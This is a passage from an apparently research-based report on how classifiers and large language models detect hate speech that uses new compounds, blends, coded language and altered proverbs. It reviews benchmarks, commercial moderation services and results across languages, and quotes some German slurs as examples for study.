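The 84% precision also depends on having equal numbers of hateful and safe tweets. With that split, it implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the safe tweets. If the error rates stayed the same on a platform where 3% of tweets are hateful, then out of 10,000 tweets the classifier would catch about 250 of the 300 hateful ones but also flag about 1,500 safe ones. Precision would drop to about 14%.

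### Why letter sequences help with new words

A new compound or blend may consist almost entirely of sequences that the classifier has already seen. Suppose the training tweets contain the words in the last column below, but not the new words. *Religioten* ("religiots") and *Grüfri*, an insult for a Green modelled on *Nafri*, come from the tweets Jaki and De Smedt studied.

| New word | Three-letter sequences | Where they occur in the training tweets |
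|---|---|---|
| *Steinzeitmoslem* | 13 | 7 in *Steinzeitislam*, 4 in *Moslem*, 2 nowhere |
| *Religioten* | 8 | 5 in *Religion*, 3 in *Idioten* |
| *Grüfri* | 4 | 1 in *Grüne*, 1 in *Nafri*, 2 nowhere |

The classifier recognises most of *Steinzeitmoslem* without splitting it correctly or having an entry for it. The same applies to plurals and misspellings. For example, *Flüchtlinge* ("refugees") contains all eight three-letter sequences of *Flüchtling* and adds only *nge*. The method works less well for *Nafri* and *Grüfri* because they are so short, and *fri* also occurs in *Afrika* and *Frieden* ("peace").

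But a familiar sequence isn't necessarily a sign of hostility. One of the seven from *Steinzeit* is *ein*, the German word for "a". The three from *Idioten* also occur in *Patrioten* ("patriots"), a word the far-right profiles used much more than the comparison group did. The classifier may well flag *Religioten*, but it would do so partly because these users like to call themselves patriots.

The classifier could also flag *Steinzeitmoslem* for the wrong reason. Jaki and De Smedt estimated how strongly each word was associated with the hateful tweets. *Muslime* ("Muslims") scored 82% and *Kopftuch* ("headscarf") 85%. If the character sequences in *Moslem* have similar weights, the insult gets a high score largely because it mentions Muslims, and a Muslim's post about going to work would also score high if it mentioned them.

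Jaki and De Smedt found that their classifier wrongly associated *Diät* ("diet") with hate speech because many hateful tweets complained about a *Diätenerhöhung*, a pay rise for politicians. *Diät* has only two three-letter sequences, and both occur in the longer word. Such overlap helps a classifier recognise new insults, but it also led this one to link dieting with hate speech.

Letter sequences help little with altered proverbs. In the tweet about the foreign that "lies so near", the longest piece of text the classifier can use as a clue is a pair of neighbouring words, such as *das Fremde*. It can learn that *Fremde* ("foreign" or "foreigners") is common in hateful tweets, but it doesn't store the proverb, so it can't detect that *Gute* ("good") is missing.

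### Does the score measure hate, or authors and topics?

An F1 of 84% doesn't show that the classifier decoded any wordplay, because the hateful and safe tweets also differed in author and topic. Either difference would help the classifier tell them apart.

The more obvious problem is that the hateful tweets came from only 112 profiles, one of which posted nearly 3,000. Because Jaki and De Smedt divided the collection by tweet, the classifier could learn a user's habits from some tweets and recognise them in others. They acknowledge that it may have overfitted to the style of the most prolific users, memorising their quirks instead of learning general patterns.

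A program that only distinguished tweets about refugees and crime from tweets about holidays and family would also do quite well against the 30,000 tweets from ordinary users. The politicians' tweets make this harder, but politicians also write more formally than most people. Yin and Zubiaga describe a similar problem in a well-known English dataset, where "football" and "announcer" were among the words most closely associated with hate.

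Jaki and De Smedt ran four further tests on material they had kept out of training:

| Test material | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 most offensive tweets from the far-right profiles | 92% flagged |
| 1,000 least offensive tweets from the far-right profiles | 76% judged safe |
| 1,000 pages from a far-right conspiracy website | 98% flagged |
| 100 random articles from German Wikipedia | 90% judged safe |

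The classifier labelled most of the least offensive tweets safe even though they came from the far-right profiles, which is the best evidence that it did more than recognise authors. It may still have relied on topic, because the least offensive tweets were probably also the least political. The 92% for the most offensive tweets is encouraging, but those tweets are likely to contain a lot of open abuse, which is the easiest kind to detect.

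A stricter test would use hostile and friendly posts about refugees, all written by people with no posts in the training data. It would also report separate scores for compounds, blends and altered proverbs, which Jaki and De Smedt's results don't include.

### What neural classifiers add

Later classifiers mostly use neural networks, which can combine clues in more complicated ways than adding up weights. Many start from word embeddings, which are similar for words that occur in similar contexts. If the training posts call people "vermin", such a classifier may therefore also react to "pests".

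BERT and related models compute a new vector for each word from the sentence around it. "Dog" gets different vectors in a post about a lost pet and in a post about a religious group. These models also use subword tokens, so they can get some information from an unfamiliar word.

Classifiers were slow to improve on character n-grams, which are short sequences of characters. According to Yin and Zubiaga, several studies found that a simple classifier using character n-grams did as well as sophisticated neural networks. Three other studies compared networks that take letters, words or both as input, and reached completely different conclusions about which was best. BERT and its variants then did very well in hate speech competitions.

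Classifiers still had trouble with new wording. Yin and Zubiaga cite a study by Qian and colleagues in which rare words and implicit expressions were the two main causes of missed hate speech. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, where code words have their ordinary meanings. Researchers have trained embeddings on a million tweets from white supremacist hashtags and users. In these embeddings, "race" is closer to words about ethnicity than to words about sport, but a classifier built on them did not consistently outperform BERT.

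### Why slurs and group names carry so much weight

Training teaches a classifier to use any clue that predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to the post's meaning. Slurs are strong clues, and the ordinary names of groups are too. People who attack a group usually name it, and datasets contain too few friendly or neutral posts that mention those groups.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in HateXplain, a dataset of short English posts, 85% of sentences containing neutral names for marginalised groups were labelled "hate speech". A program could flag all such sentences with 85% precision by checking only for those names, so training on this kind of data does little to teach a classifier to use the rest of the sentence.

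Tests on the live-streaming platform Twitch show that a moderation system in use can depend heavily on slurs to detect hate speech. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent over 107,000 comments through Twitch's AutoMod tool in private channels. The comments came from four datasets, including one that people wrote to fool classifiers.

At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages, but only 6.8% of those in the two datasets of implicit hate. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages that contained none, AutoMod removed every one. This is good evidence that the slurs triggered the removals, since the rest of each message stayed the same. AutoMod also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach people or to encourage a group.

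General profanity causes many false alarms as well. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested open-source classifiers and a commercial service on tweets in several languages and used the best one for each language. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were profane or aggressive but didn't target a protected group. An operator can't solve this problem by acting only on the classifier's most confident predictions.

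### Testing one kind of expression at a time

A classifier can get a high overall F1 score by handling the most common kind of post well, even if it fails on others. Functional tests can reveal these failures by testing one kind of expression at a time. The best-known set of these tests is HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. It has 3,901 short English test cases in 29 categories, including slurs, threats, altered spellings and counter-speech (replies that oppose hate).

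The categories include harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. For example, a hateful case might say that the writer hates gay people, and a counter-speech case might quote that statement to condemn it. A classifier that reacts only to the words will flag both, scoring 100% on the first category and 0% on the second.

Successors use the same approach in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers languages of Southeast Asia.

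According to Hartmann and colleagues, Röttger and colleagues found that Perspective, a free moderation service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, had fewer weaknesses than the research models they tested. But it still had serious trouble with counter-speech, negation and slurs that a group has reclaimed.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three fairly small language models on the HateCheck cases without training them for the task. The best, Llama 3, reached a macro-F1 of 84.8, about the same as the German classifier on its own data. Yet it misclassified 93.75% of counter-speech such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!"

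They also tried adding definitions of hate speech to the instructions. For Mistral, one of the other two models, they report the share of errors in three groups of tests:

| Group of tests | No definition | Definition that mentions indirect hate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text that resembles hate | 34.8% | 28.4% |
| Hate in altered spelling | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| Special forms, including indirect hate | 18.8% | 15.7% |

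The definition helped slightly in all three groups. Another definition, which explained that some offensive content isn't hate speech, further reduced errors on harmless text, to 23.3%. But it raised errors on altered spellings to 29.2%. The effects also varied by model, and Llama 3 did best on HateCheck with no definition.

A good score on a functional test is weaker evidence than a bad one because the test sentences are short and artificial, and a classifier can learn their style. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained a classifier on HateCheck cases. Its results improved mainly on closely related categories and got worse on ordinary hate speech data. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 may have seen HateCheck during training, which would inflate its score.

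HateCheck also has no category for newly coined compounds, blends or altered proverbs. Its closest tests use altered spellings, but these are spellings of words the classifier may already know.

### What commercial services missed in 2024

Many websites send each comment to a commercial service that returns a score, rather than training their own classifier. Hartmann and colleagues tested five of these services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They sent over five million queries between March and August 2024, and got consistent results when they repeated the main tests after about three months.

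The evaluation used four English datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contain mostly implicit hate. ToxiGen's examples are largely machine-written, while SBIC's are real posts. HateXplain and Civil Comments contain more explicit abuse. In the table below, "missed" is the share of hateful examples that the service did not flag, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless examples that it flagged.

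| Service | ToxiGen: missed | ToxiGen: false alarms | SBIC: missed | SBIC: false alarms | HateXplain: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 25% | 13% | 44% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 22% | 50% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 42% | 32% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 6% | 53% | 9% | 41% |
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 55% | 22% | 42% |

OpenAI's 33% figure is probably a mistake. Hartmann and colleagues report that OpenAI's classifier was 70.3% accurate on ToxiGen. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples, and 5.6% of the harmless ones wrongly flagged, that accuracy implies it missed about 54% of the hateful ones, which would also be close to its result on SBIC.

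Google missed relatively little, but only because it flagged so much. Hartmann and colleagues describe a set of 400 ToxiGen examples about Jewish people, half of them harmless. Google flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Some misses depend on the threshold the operator sets. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen examples, yet its ROC-AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful example higher than a harmless one. A lower threshold would have caught more hate, but with a false alarm rate above 1%. Most of the services gave customers little guidance on choosing a threshold.

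To see whether group names influenced the hate scores, the researchers took sentences that named a majority group and replaced only the name with that of a minority group, using neutral words for both. Most minority names raised the score. "Gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while names for Latin Americans often lowered it slightly.

Researchers hid individual words in misclassified sentences and measured how the classifier's score changed. Words like "gay", "jews" and "muslim" often pushed harmless sentences over the threshold for hate speech. In hateful sentences that the classifier missed, positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score, which is a particular problem for detecting ironic praise.

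Two of the researchers also sorted a sample of about 2,000 errors by hand. These are the ranges across the five services:

| Type of error | Share of that service's sampled errors |
|---|---|
| **Missed hate** | |
| Implicit hate | 19–28% |
| Target named indirectly or with an unfamiliar word | 8–15% |
| Positive word misled the service | 4–9% |
| Altered spelling | 0–3% |
| **False alarms** | |
| Neutral sentence naming a group | 6–27% |
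| Slur that did not make the sentence hateful | 5–23% |
| Counter-speech | 6–9% |

Altered spelling caused very few of the misses. Unfamiliar names for a target caused several times as many, which fits the difficulties with *Goldstück* and *Transfernomaden*. These shares are approximate, partly because the researchers disagreed with the dataset's label in 7–12% of the supposed misses and were unsure about another 12–18%. More of these doubts concerned the machine-written ToxiGen examples than real posts.

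The services have changed since 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. Perspective API's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Many platforms are turning to language models that follow a written policy.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how eight models handle reclaimed slurs. Each of the 300 test posts contained one of three slurs and had been judged by at least five members of the relevant community. None of the models reliably agreed with these judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Models built for moderation did not consistently outperform general-purpose ones. Adding explicit definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

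This is a small test of one difficult case, and some of the models tested, such as GPT-4o, are well behind the best current ones. Some moderation systems report only whether a post is unsafe. Chance and Chang counted an "unsafe" result as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, although the system might have flagged the post for something else. Still, the results suggest that replacing a classifier with a language model doesn't by itself end the reliance on slurs.

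### Which clues each device hides

None of these tests gives separate results for compounds, blends and altered proverbs. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by sorting implicit hate into six devices: irony, metaphor, pun, idiom, abbreviation and argot (a group's private language). These covered about 80% of 200 samples from a Chinese dataset, although the three people who sorted the samples agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.43).

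The devices cause different errors because they hide different clues. The table below applies this to the German examples, assuming a classifier trained on older posts. "Word identity" means the training data included the word in this sense. "Word parts" means the classifier can identify the source words. "Tone" means the wording is openly hostile. "World knowledge" covers stereotypes and events that the post doesn't explain. A dash means the classifier has the clue or doesn't need it.

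| Device | Word identity | Word parts | Original phrase | Target | Tone | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound with an abusive part (*Asylschmarotzer*) | Missing | – | – | – | – | – |
| Compound with harmless parts (*Steinzeitmoslem*) | Missing | – | – | – | Missing | Missing |
| Blend (*Krimigrant*) | Missing | Partly missing | – | – | Partly missing | – |
| Metaphor in ordinary words ("flooding with" a group) | – | – | – | – | Missing | Partly missing |
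| Altered proverb ("the foreign lies so near") | – | – | Missing | Partly missing | Missing | Partly missing |
| Ironic praise (*Goldstück*) | Missing | – | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

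## Can large language models interpret wording they have not seen before?

A large language model has read far more text than any set of labelled posts contains, so it may already know many of the German words in the table above. But it will also meet words that people coined after its training, or that were too rare for it to learn. How well it copes depends on three abilities:

1. Knowing the word. The model saw *Krimigrant* often enough in training to define it without any context.
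2. Inferring the word from use. The model doesn't know *Krimigrant*, but works out the meaning from its parts and from the rest of the post.
3. Judging the use. The model decides whether this particular post attacks people.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might define *Krimigrant* correctly and still flag a linguist who quotes it, or correctly flag an openly hostile post without understanding the new word in it. Most published tests measure knowing and inferring, mainly with harmless words.

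### Words newer than the model

*KoAGE*, the Korean test that included blends, is especially useful for measuring what models know because it dates every word. Its researchers collected 4,271 neologisms from newspapers, chats, video comments and other sources, and looked for the earliest use of each. They could then split the words by each model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. They tested 21 models with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026.

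In the main task, a model defines a word in one sentence, given either the word alone or the word and one example of its use. Another model compares the answer with a reference definition. The table shows the percentage of full matches. "Older" and "newer" mean before and after the model's cutoff. Open-weight models are models that anyone can download.

| Models | Older words, alone | Older words, with an example | Newer words, alone | Newer words, with an example |
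|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 proprietary models (average) | 34.7 | 51.7 | 11.1 | 31.2 |
| 8 open-weight models (average) | 11.1 | 31.4 | 1.1 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.5 | 70.0 | 19.5 | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.8 | 62.2 | 11.2 | 41.8 |

Models can define fewer of the more recent words, even among those that appeared well before their knowledge cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a cutoff of February 2026, could define 69% of the words the researchers collected from the web for 2020, 42% of those for 2025 and 26% of those for 2026. Each of the five models the researchers compared year by year could define only 13–30% of the words from its own cutoff year.

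The likely reason is that new words have not yet appeared in many texts. Words that were at least five years old at the cutoff occurred in a median of 14 documents in the researchers' collection, compared with 6 for words no more than a year old. Retraining a model therefore helps most with older words. A current model's training data can include years of texts containing *Krimigrant*, which was already in use by 2019, but few if any containing a blend coined last month.

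Models could define some words that appeared after their training cutoff, probably by guessing from the parts. The proprietary models defined 19.5% of the newer words whose form made the meaning fairly clear, but only 1.9% of the most opaque ones. If German works the same way, a new compound like *Steinzeitmoslem* should be much easier for a model to interpret than a short blend like *Nafri*.

Models could score higher than they did in this test. The reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and every model was told to answer "don't know" rather than guess, with "don't know" counted as wrong. A moderation system could allow guesses and use a higher reasoning setting. The newest model in the test came out in August 2026, and stronger ones are now available. The figures for newer words are rough, because only 82 of the words were newer than GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff. The model's 19.5%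 on those words could easily be 8 points too high or too low.

### What the surrounding post adds

One example of a word in use raised the proprietary models' average on newer words by about 20 points. The two averages cover slightly different sets of words, because some words had no suitable example. In a stricter comparison, limited to newer words that a model had failed to define without an example, the proprietary models defined 25.8% when given one.

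When given an example, GPT-5.6 Sol fully defined 42% of 53 newer words and partly defined another 28%. A partial definition may be enough to moderate a post. For instance, a model that identifies a word as an insult for migrants doesn't also need to identify the exact accusation.

Examples helped most with the words that were hardest to guess. These are the proprietary models' averages on older words in *KoAGE*:

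| Type of word | Defined from the word alone | Defined with an example |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds | 36.0% | 51.5% |
| Blends | 28.0% | 50.6% |
| Abbreviations | 23.1% | 41.3% |

Blends were nearly as easy to interpret as compounds when models were given an example. This fits the earlier finding that BERT identified the source words of English blends about twice as often when it was given the sentence containing the blend.

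*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found that examples help. Nine models defined 1,785 Korean neologisms from newspapers, and a model scored the definitions out of 10. GPT-5.4, the best model, averaged 7.5 from the word alone and 8.7 with an example. Models scored worse on more recent words, but the decline was smaller when they had an example. A lexicographer who checked 250 of GPT-5.4's definitions scored them slightly lower than the scoring model did.

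Both Korean studies also asked models to choose the missing neologism in a sentence. In *KoAGE*, the proprietary models chose correctly among four options for 83% of newer words. In the test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 66%, although many of the words were several years old. Much of the difference is probably due to the wrong options, since *KoAGE* replaced any that fitted the sentence, whereas Lee and colleagues deliberately included plausible ones. Moderation can resemble the harder test, because a neutral word for refugees and an insulting one often fit the same sentence.

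A third test, *CNEO-BENCH* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), covers 4,759 Chinese neologisms. Kimi K2.5, the best of 18 models, correctly defined 68% from the word alone, and GPT-5.1 defined 51%. Three of the strongest models all failed on the same 1,058 words. With one example sentence per word, each model defined 37–50% of these, and with three sentences, 53–67%. But a language model that had been given the definitions wrote the examples, so they probably reveal more about the word than an ordinary post would.

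Web search helped models define new words more than a single example did. Among the words in *KoAGE* that were newer than its cutoff, GPT-5.6 Sol fully defined 23% when given the words alone, 42% with an example and 70% with search. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 11% to 42% and then to 65%. Each model was tested on only about 50 such words. Search also depends on what is online, and a newly coined word may appear only in the post that the system has to judge.

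### Finding the meaning but not the source words

People who see an unfamiliar blend often try to work out which words it came from. Language models are weak at this, even when they can explain what the blend means.

Lee and colleagues tested whether models can interpret unfamiliar wording, using 396 Korean blends and abbreviations. One was *danmato*, from *dalda* ("to be sweet") and *tomato*. The models had to name the source words of each item. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of source words a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. GPT-5.4 scored 50, and the nine models averaged 27. Linguistics students did better than GPT-5.4 on a subset of the words.

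The Chinese test measures both skills on the same words. Many Chinese neologisms replace a phrase with characters that sound similar, such as a string that literally reads "rain woman no melon" and stands for "none of your business". Zhao and colleagues found that, across five models, 24–54% of the expressions of this kind that a model had defined correctly were ones it could not restore to the original phrase, even with an example sentence. The models usually gave a paraphrase instead. Kimi K2.5 correctly defined one expression that stands for "lose one's wits", but gave a similar word that means "dementia" as the original phrase.

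*KoAGE* asked the easier question of how each word was formed. The model chose from six options. Five named a process, such as compounding, blending or abbreviation, and showed a proposed breakdown of the word. The sixth was that the word could not be broken down. The researchers then repeated the question with the word's definition included.

| Proprietary models (average) | From the word alone | With the definition |
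|---|---|---|
| Older words | 53.9% | 57.2% |
| Newer words | 48.5% | 59.3% |

The definition helped much more with newer words than with older ones. For older words, it corrected 12.0% of the answers but made another 8.6% wrong. The researchers think the difference arises because a model already has an analysis of a familiar word and doesn't revise it when given the correct meaning. Some of the remaining errors are debatable, because human annotators also disagreed about the boundary between, for example, abbreviations and blends.

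This weakness need not prevent a language model from moderating such posts. A keyword filter needs the exact string, but a model that interprets *Krimigrant* as "criminal migrant" can assess the post without identifying *kriminell* as a source word. The weakness would matter if an operator used the model only to restore the source words and then looked those up in a lexicon, because the lookup would fail whenever the model gave a paraphrase that wasn't on the list.

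### Old words with new meanings

*Goldstück* is a different problem because the word is familiar and only its meaning is new. Both Korean tests leave out such words because new meanings are hard to date. The Chinese test includes 850 of them, such as the expression for "fish farming", which now also means keeping several romantic prospects at once.

GPT-5.1 could define only 55% of these new meanings from the word alone. But when Zhao and colleagues gave it four sentences containing the same word, it identified the one that used the new meaning 96% of the time. Several other models did equally well.

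That is encouraging for words like *Goldstück*, since a moderation system always has the post as well as the word. But the researchers told the model that one of the four sentences used a new meaning, and it could compare that sentence with three ordinary ones. A system reading a single post doesn't have that help. The researchers also removed harmful entries from their collection, so the result is not direct evidence about hateful words.

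### Telling a model how people hide meaning

The tests so far point the model to the unfamiliar word, whereas a moderation system has to notice it first. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models can notice coded language, wording that hides its intended meaning from outsiders or software.

The researchers collected 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts in English, partly by searching for terms linked to coded language. Two trained annotators marked every coded passage and found at least one in 44.8% of the posts. The researchers then asked three models whether each post contained coded language and which passages were coded. Every prompt included the same four examples, and some also listed ways of hiding meaning. The researchers' own list has 11 of these, including altered spelling, words that sound alike, newly formed words and metaphor.

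They tested the same prompts on 800 Chinese restaurant and business reviews that other researchers had collected and labelled. The table shows macro-F1 for deciding whether a post or review was coded.

| Model | English, no list | English, with list | Chinese, no list | Chinese, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.771 | 0.839 | 0.496 | 0.672 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.816 | 0.830 | 0.708 | 0.807 |
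| DeepSeek V4 | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.443 | 0.567 |

The list helped every model in both languages, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained little in English. A classifier trained on character n-grams scored 0.667 on the English posts when the researchers excluded posts found with the same search term from its training data. Every language model scored higher, even without the list.

A list has to be fairly complete to be useful. The researchers also tested four older lists, and GPT-5.4 performed slightly worse in English with two of them than with no list. An incomplete list may lead the model to ignore anything that isn't on it.

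For the English posts, the researchers also reported how many coded posts of each type GPT-5.4 caught. The types closest to the devices in this report are below, with altered spelling for comparison:

| Mechanism | Posts | Caught without the list | Caught with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| New word formation, as in blends and compounds | 56 | 52% | 82% |
| New meaning for an existing word or sign | 128 | 56% | 71% |
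| Metaphor or association | 45 | 73% | 93% |
| Indirect description | 135 | 65% | 76% |
| Altered spelling | 151 | 80% | 94% |

For new word formations, recall rose from 0.518 to 0.821 (from 29 to 46 of the 56 posts). This breakdown may make the researchers' list look better than it is, because they sorted the posts into its categories, and the posts might be grouped differently under another list. This is less of a concern for the overall scores, because the annotators marked the coded passages before assigning any mechanism. The Chinese results are the best evidence that the list works more generally, because other people had labelled those reviews using a different scheme.

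The list also made the models more likely to mark passages as coded. In the English posts, GPT-5.4 found 48% of the exact coded passages without the list and 62% with it, but the share of its marked passages that were correct fell from 79% to 71%. That share fell less for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose slightly for DeepSeek V4.

The published scores imply that, with the list, GPT-5.4 caught about 77% of the coded English posts, up from 60%, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the ordinary ones, up from 7%. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore suggest using the list for initial screening rather than automatic enforcement.

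### Coded complaints about restaurants

The Chinese reviews show why coded language shouldn't be treated as hate speech. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) examines how Chinese-speaking customers hide complaints on Google Maps. One review uses the English phrase "newspaper eat". The Mandarin for "not tasty" is *bu hao chi*, which sounds like *bao chi* when said quickly, and *bao chi* can be read as "newspaper eat". The reviewer is warning other Chinese speakers about the food in a way that the owner probably won't understand.

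Customers may write like this because they fear retaliation or don't want the review to be hidden. Complaining about a meal isn't hate speech, so the way someone disguises a meaning doesn't show whether it is harmful. Firoozfar and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where vulnerable people use coded language to discuss sensitive subjects safely.

A post can also be hateful without being coded. The insult in *Steinzeitmoslem* is explicit, so a system that looked only for hidden meanings might reasonably not flag it.

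Coded reviews also seem to be rare. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 Chinese-language restaurant reviews and found only 19 coded ones (0.35%). A program with GPT-5.4's estimated error rates on the English posts would flag about 520 ordinary reviews along with about 15 of the 19 coded ones, few if any of which would be hate speech.

The researchers found more examples by searching for expressions they had already identified, then adding each new expression to the search list. This method has the same weakness as other keyword sampling. Their final dataset has 7,744 reviews, 900 of which contain coded language. Given a definition and some examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 detected the coded reviews with an F1 of 0.78. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 92% of them, but a third of the reviews it flagged were not coded.

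### The vocabulary of extremist forums

Extremist forums are a closer match for hate speech, and their members coin a lot of words. For *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate.

For each forum, an expert in its rhetoric judged whether using each of 3,050 candidate words elsewhere would suggest that someone belonged to the community. The experts identified 1,401 in-group words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. The researchers then gave seven open-weight models the same task. Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 of 80.0 on Incels words and 64.4 on Stormfront words.

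Incels words were easier partly because many share the same parts. For example, members add *-cel* to other words to name types of incel, as in *tallcel*. Seven such parts account for 570 of the 1,401 words. Without those words, the best F1 for Incels dropped to 71.0. The models apparently got some of their score by recognizing familiar strings, much as a substring filter would.

Llama 3.3 also had to define words from each forum, and experts marked 300 definitions for each version of the prompt. When the prompt contained only the word and an explanation of in-group language, 44.7% of the Incels definitions were correct. This rose to 90.3% when the prompt had fuller instructions and ten posts that used the word. The improvement can't be attributed to the posts alone, because the fuller instructions also named the forum and described its ideology.

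The prompt with ten posts produced 73.5% correct definitions for Stormfront words. The researchers suspect Stormfront's language is harder because it relies more on acronyms and symbols. Readers can often guess from context that an acronym is a greeting or a slogan, but not what the letters stand for.

Examples can also mislead a model. On these forums, *Apache* refers to a transphobic meme, but all ten example posts given to the model were about actual helicopters. Other mistakes could have serious consequences. In one post, Llama 3.3 interpreted the forum's slang for suicide as forming romantic relationships. A moderator who relied on that interpretation would miss a possible sign that someone was in danger.

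In-group words aren't necessarily hateful either. One Incels post is full of the forum's slang but only advises readers to exercise and look after their health. Context may even lead a model to label too many words as in-group terms. When models were asked to identify these words, example posts raised recall but lowered precision for most of the models, possibly because the prompt revealed which forum the posts came from.

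All seven models were released in 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. But developers often remove toxic text from training data so that their models won't produce it. This also gives the models fewer chances to learn what extremists mean, a problem that could persist in newer models.

### Judging whether the use is hateful

A model may still make a bad decision even with a good definition. In Chance and Chang's study of reclaimed slurs, adding definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

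*Hatevolution* (2025) describes a more direct test of judgement, using 20 language models and a set of Reddit posts. Each model judges a sentence, then judges it again after the researchers replace a word with a neologism. If the replacement shouldn't affect whether the sentence is hateful, a changed verdict suggests that the new word confused the model. The test measures consistency, so a model that called every sentence harmless would pass, and the results have to be read alongside precision and recall.

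Some evidence suggests that learning a group's vocabulary improves a model's judgement. De Kock and colleagues continued training a small language model on forum posts, then trained it to detect hate speech in a separate dataset. Training on Stormfront posts improved its detection of hatred towards immigrants, and training on Incels posts improved its detection of misogyny. The model may also have learned the forums' topics and attitudes, so the gain may not come only from vocabulary.

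Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, tested hostile neologisms specifically. They built a lexicon of Chinese expressions that, like *Goldstück*, look harmless but are now widely used in a toxic way. One is the phrase for "country girl", which has become a stigmatising label for feminists. Their system, SeTox, searches the web for current uses of an expression and gives the results to a language model, which classifies the expression as toxic or not.

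SeTox did better than recent large models even when it used a model with only about three billion parameters, very small by current standards. This is probably because the large models didn't know how people were using the words and SeTox got that information from search results. A model that small is unlikely to have better judgement than the large ones.

SeTox relies on public consensus about what an expression means, which takes time to form. When people first used *Goldstück* with contempt, a search would have returned few results supporting the new meaning and many about gold coins and terms of affection. Even today, a search can show only that the word is sometimes an insult. The model still has to determine whether the writer of a particular post means a refugee, a coin or a grandchild.

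## Is detection weaker outside English, and why?

Detection is usually weaker outside English, but the gap varies a lot. The same model can do almost as well in German as in English and very badly in Urdu. In one test on ordinary tweets, English came seventh out of eight languages.

### One method, fourteen languages

In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) tested the same models on hate speech datasets in 14 languages, nine of which are shown in the table. "Untrained" models judged posts from written instructions alone. For the last column, the researchers trained a small open model, LLaMA-3-8B, on posts in the language it was tested on, using about 9,000 posts where enough were available and fewer for languages such as Korean and Chinese. The scores are macro-F1.

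| Language | Labelled posts in the source dataset | GPT-4o, untrained | LLaMA, untrained | LLaMA, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 360,494 | 82 | 82 | 96 |
| French | 18,072 | 77 | 76 | 94 |
| German | 58,025 | 75 | 74 | 90 |
| Spanish | 29,856 | 75 | 79 | 90 |
| Turkish | 52,672 | 71 | 70 | 90 |
| Chinese | 8,065 | 67 | 66 | 75 |
| Arabic | 15,014 | 64 | 72 | 91 |
| Korean | 9,341 | 60 | 49 | 75 |
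| Urdu | 10,041 | 45 | 52 | 85 |

English scored highest in every column. But training reduced LLaMA's gap between English and Urdu from 30 points to 11, so most of the difficulty with Urdu doesn't seem to be inherent to the language. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may have smaller gaps.

A bigger problem is that each language has its own dataset, with its own definition of hate speech. The German dataset, for example, counts attacks on people for their political opinions as hate speech. Some of the 7-point gap between English and German could therefore come from differences between the datasets.

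One way to separate the effect of a new dataset from the effect of a new language is to change the dataset first, then the language. If a classifier scores 85 on its own test posts, 72 on a different dataset in the same language and 60 on a dataset in a new language, then 13 of the 25 points lost come from the change of dataset alone. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) proposes a design of this kind.

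### Similar test sentences in each language

Functional tests reduce the problem by using similar sentences in every language. *Multilingual HateCheck* has 36,582 test cases in ten languages, which native speakers adapted from English originals. A model trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts had its lowest macro-F1 scores in Hindi (58.1) and Arabic (59.4) and its highest in Mandarin (71.5), with German fourth at 68.9. English wasn't included, so the results don't show whether detection is weaker outside English.

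The differences between languages came mainly from false alarms. F1 on hateful cases varied by less than 8 points across the ten languages, while F1 on harmless cases ranged from 37.7 in Hindi to 61.1 in Mandarin. The model correctly classified 81% of positive statements about protected groups in Italian, but only 40% in Hindi. Moderation that relied on this model would often remove harmless posts by Hindi speakers.

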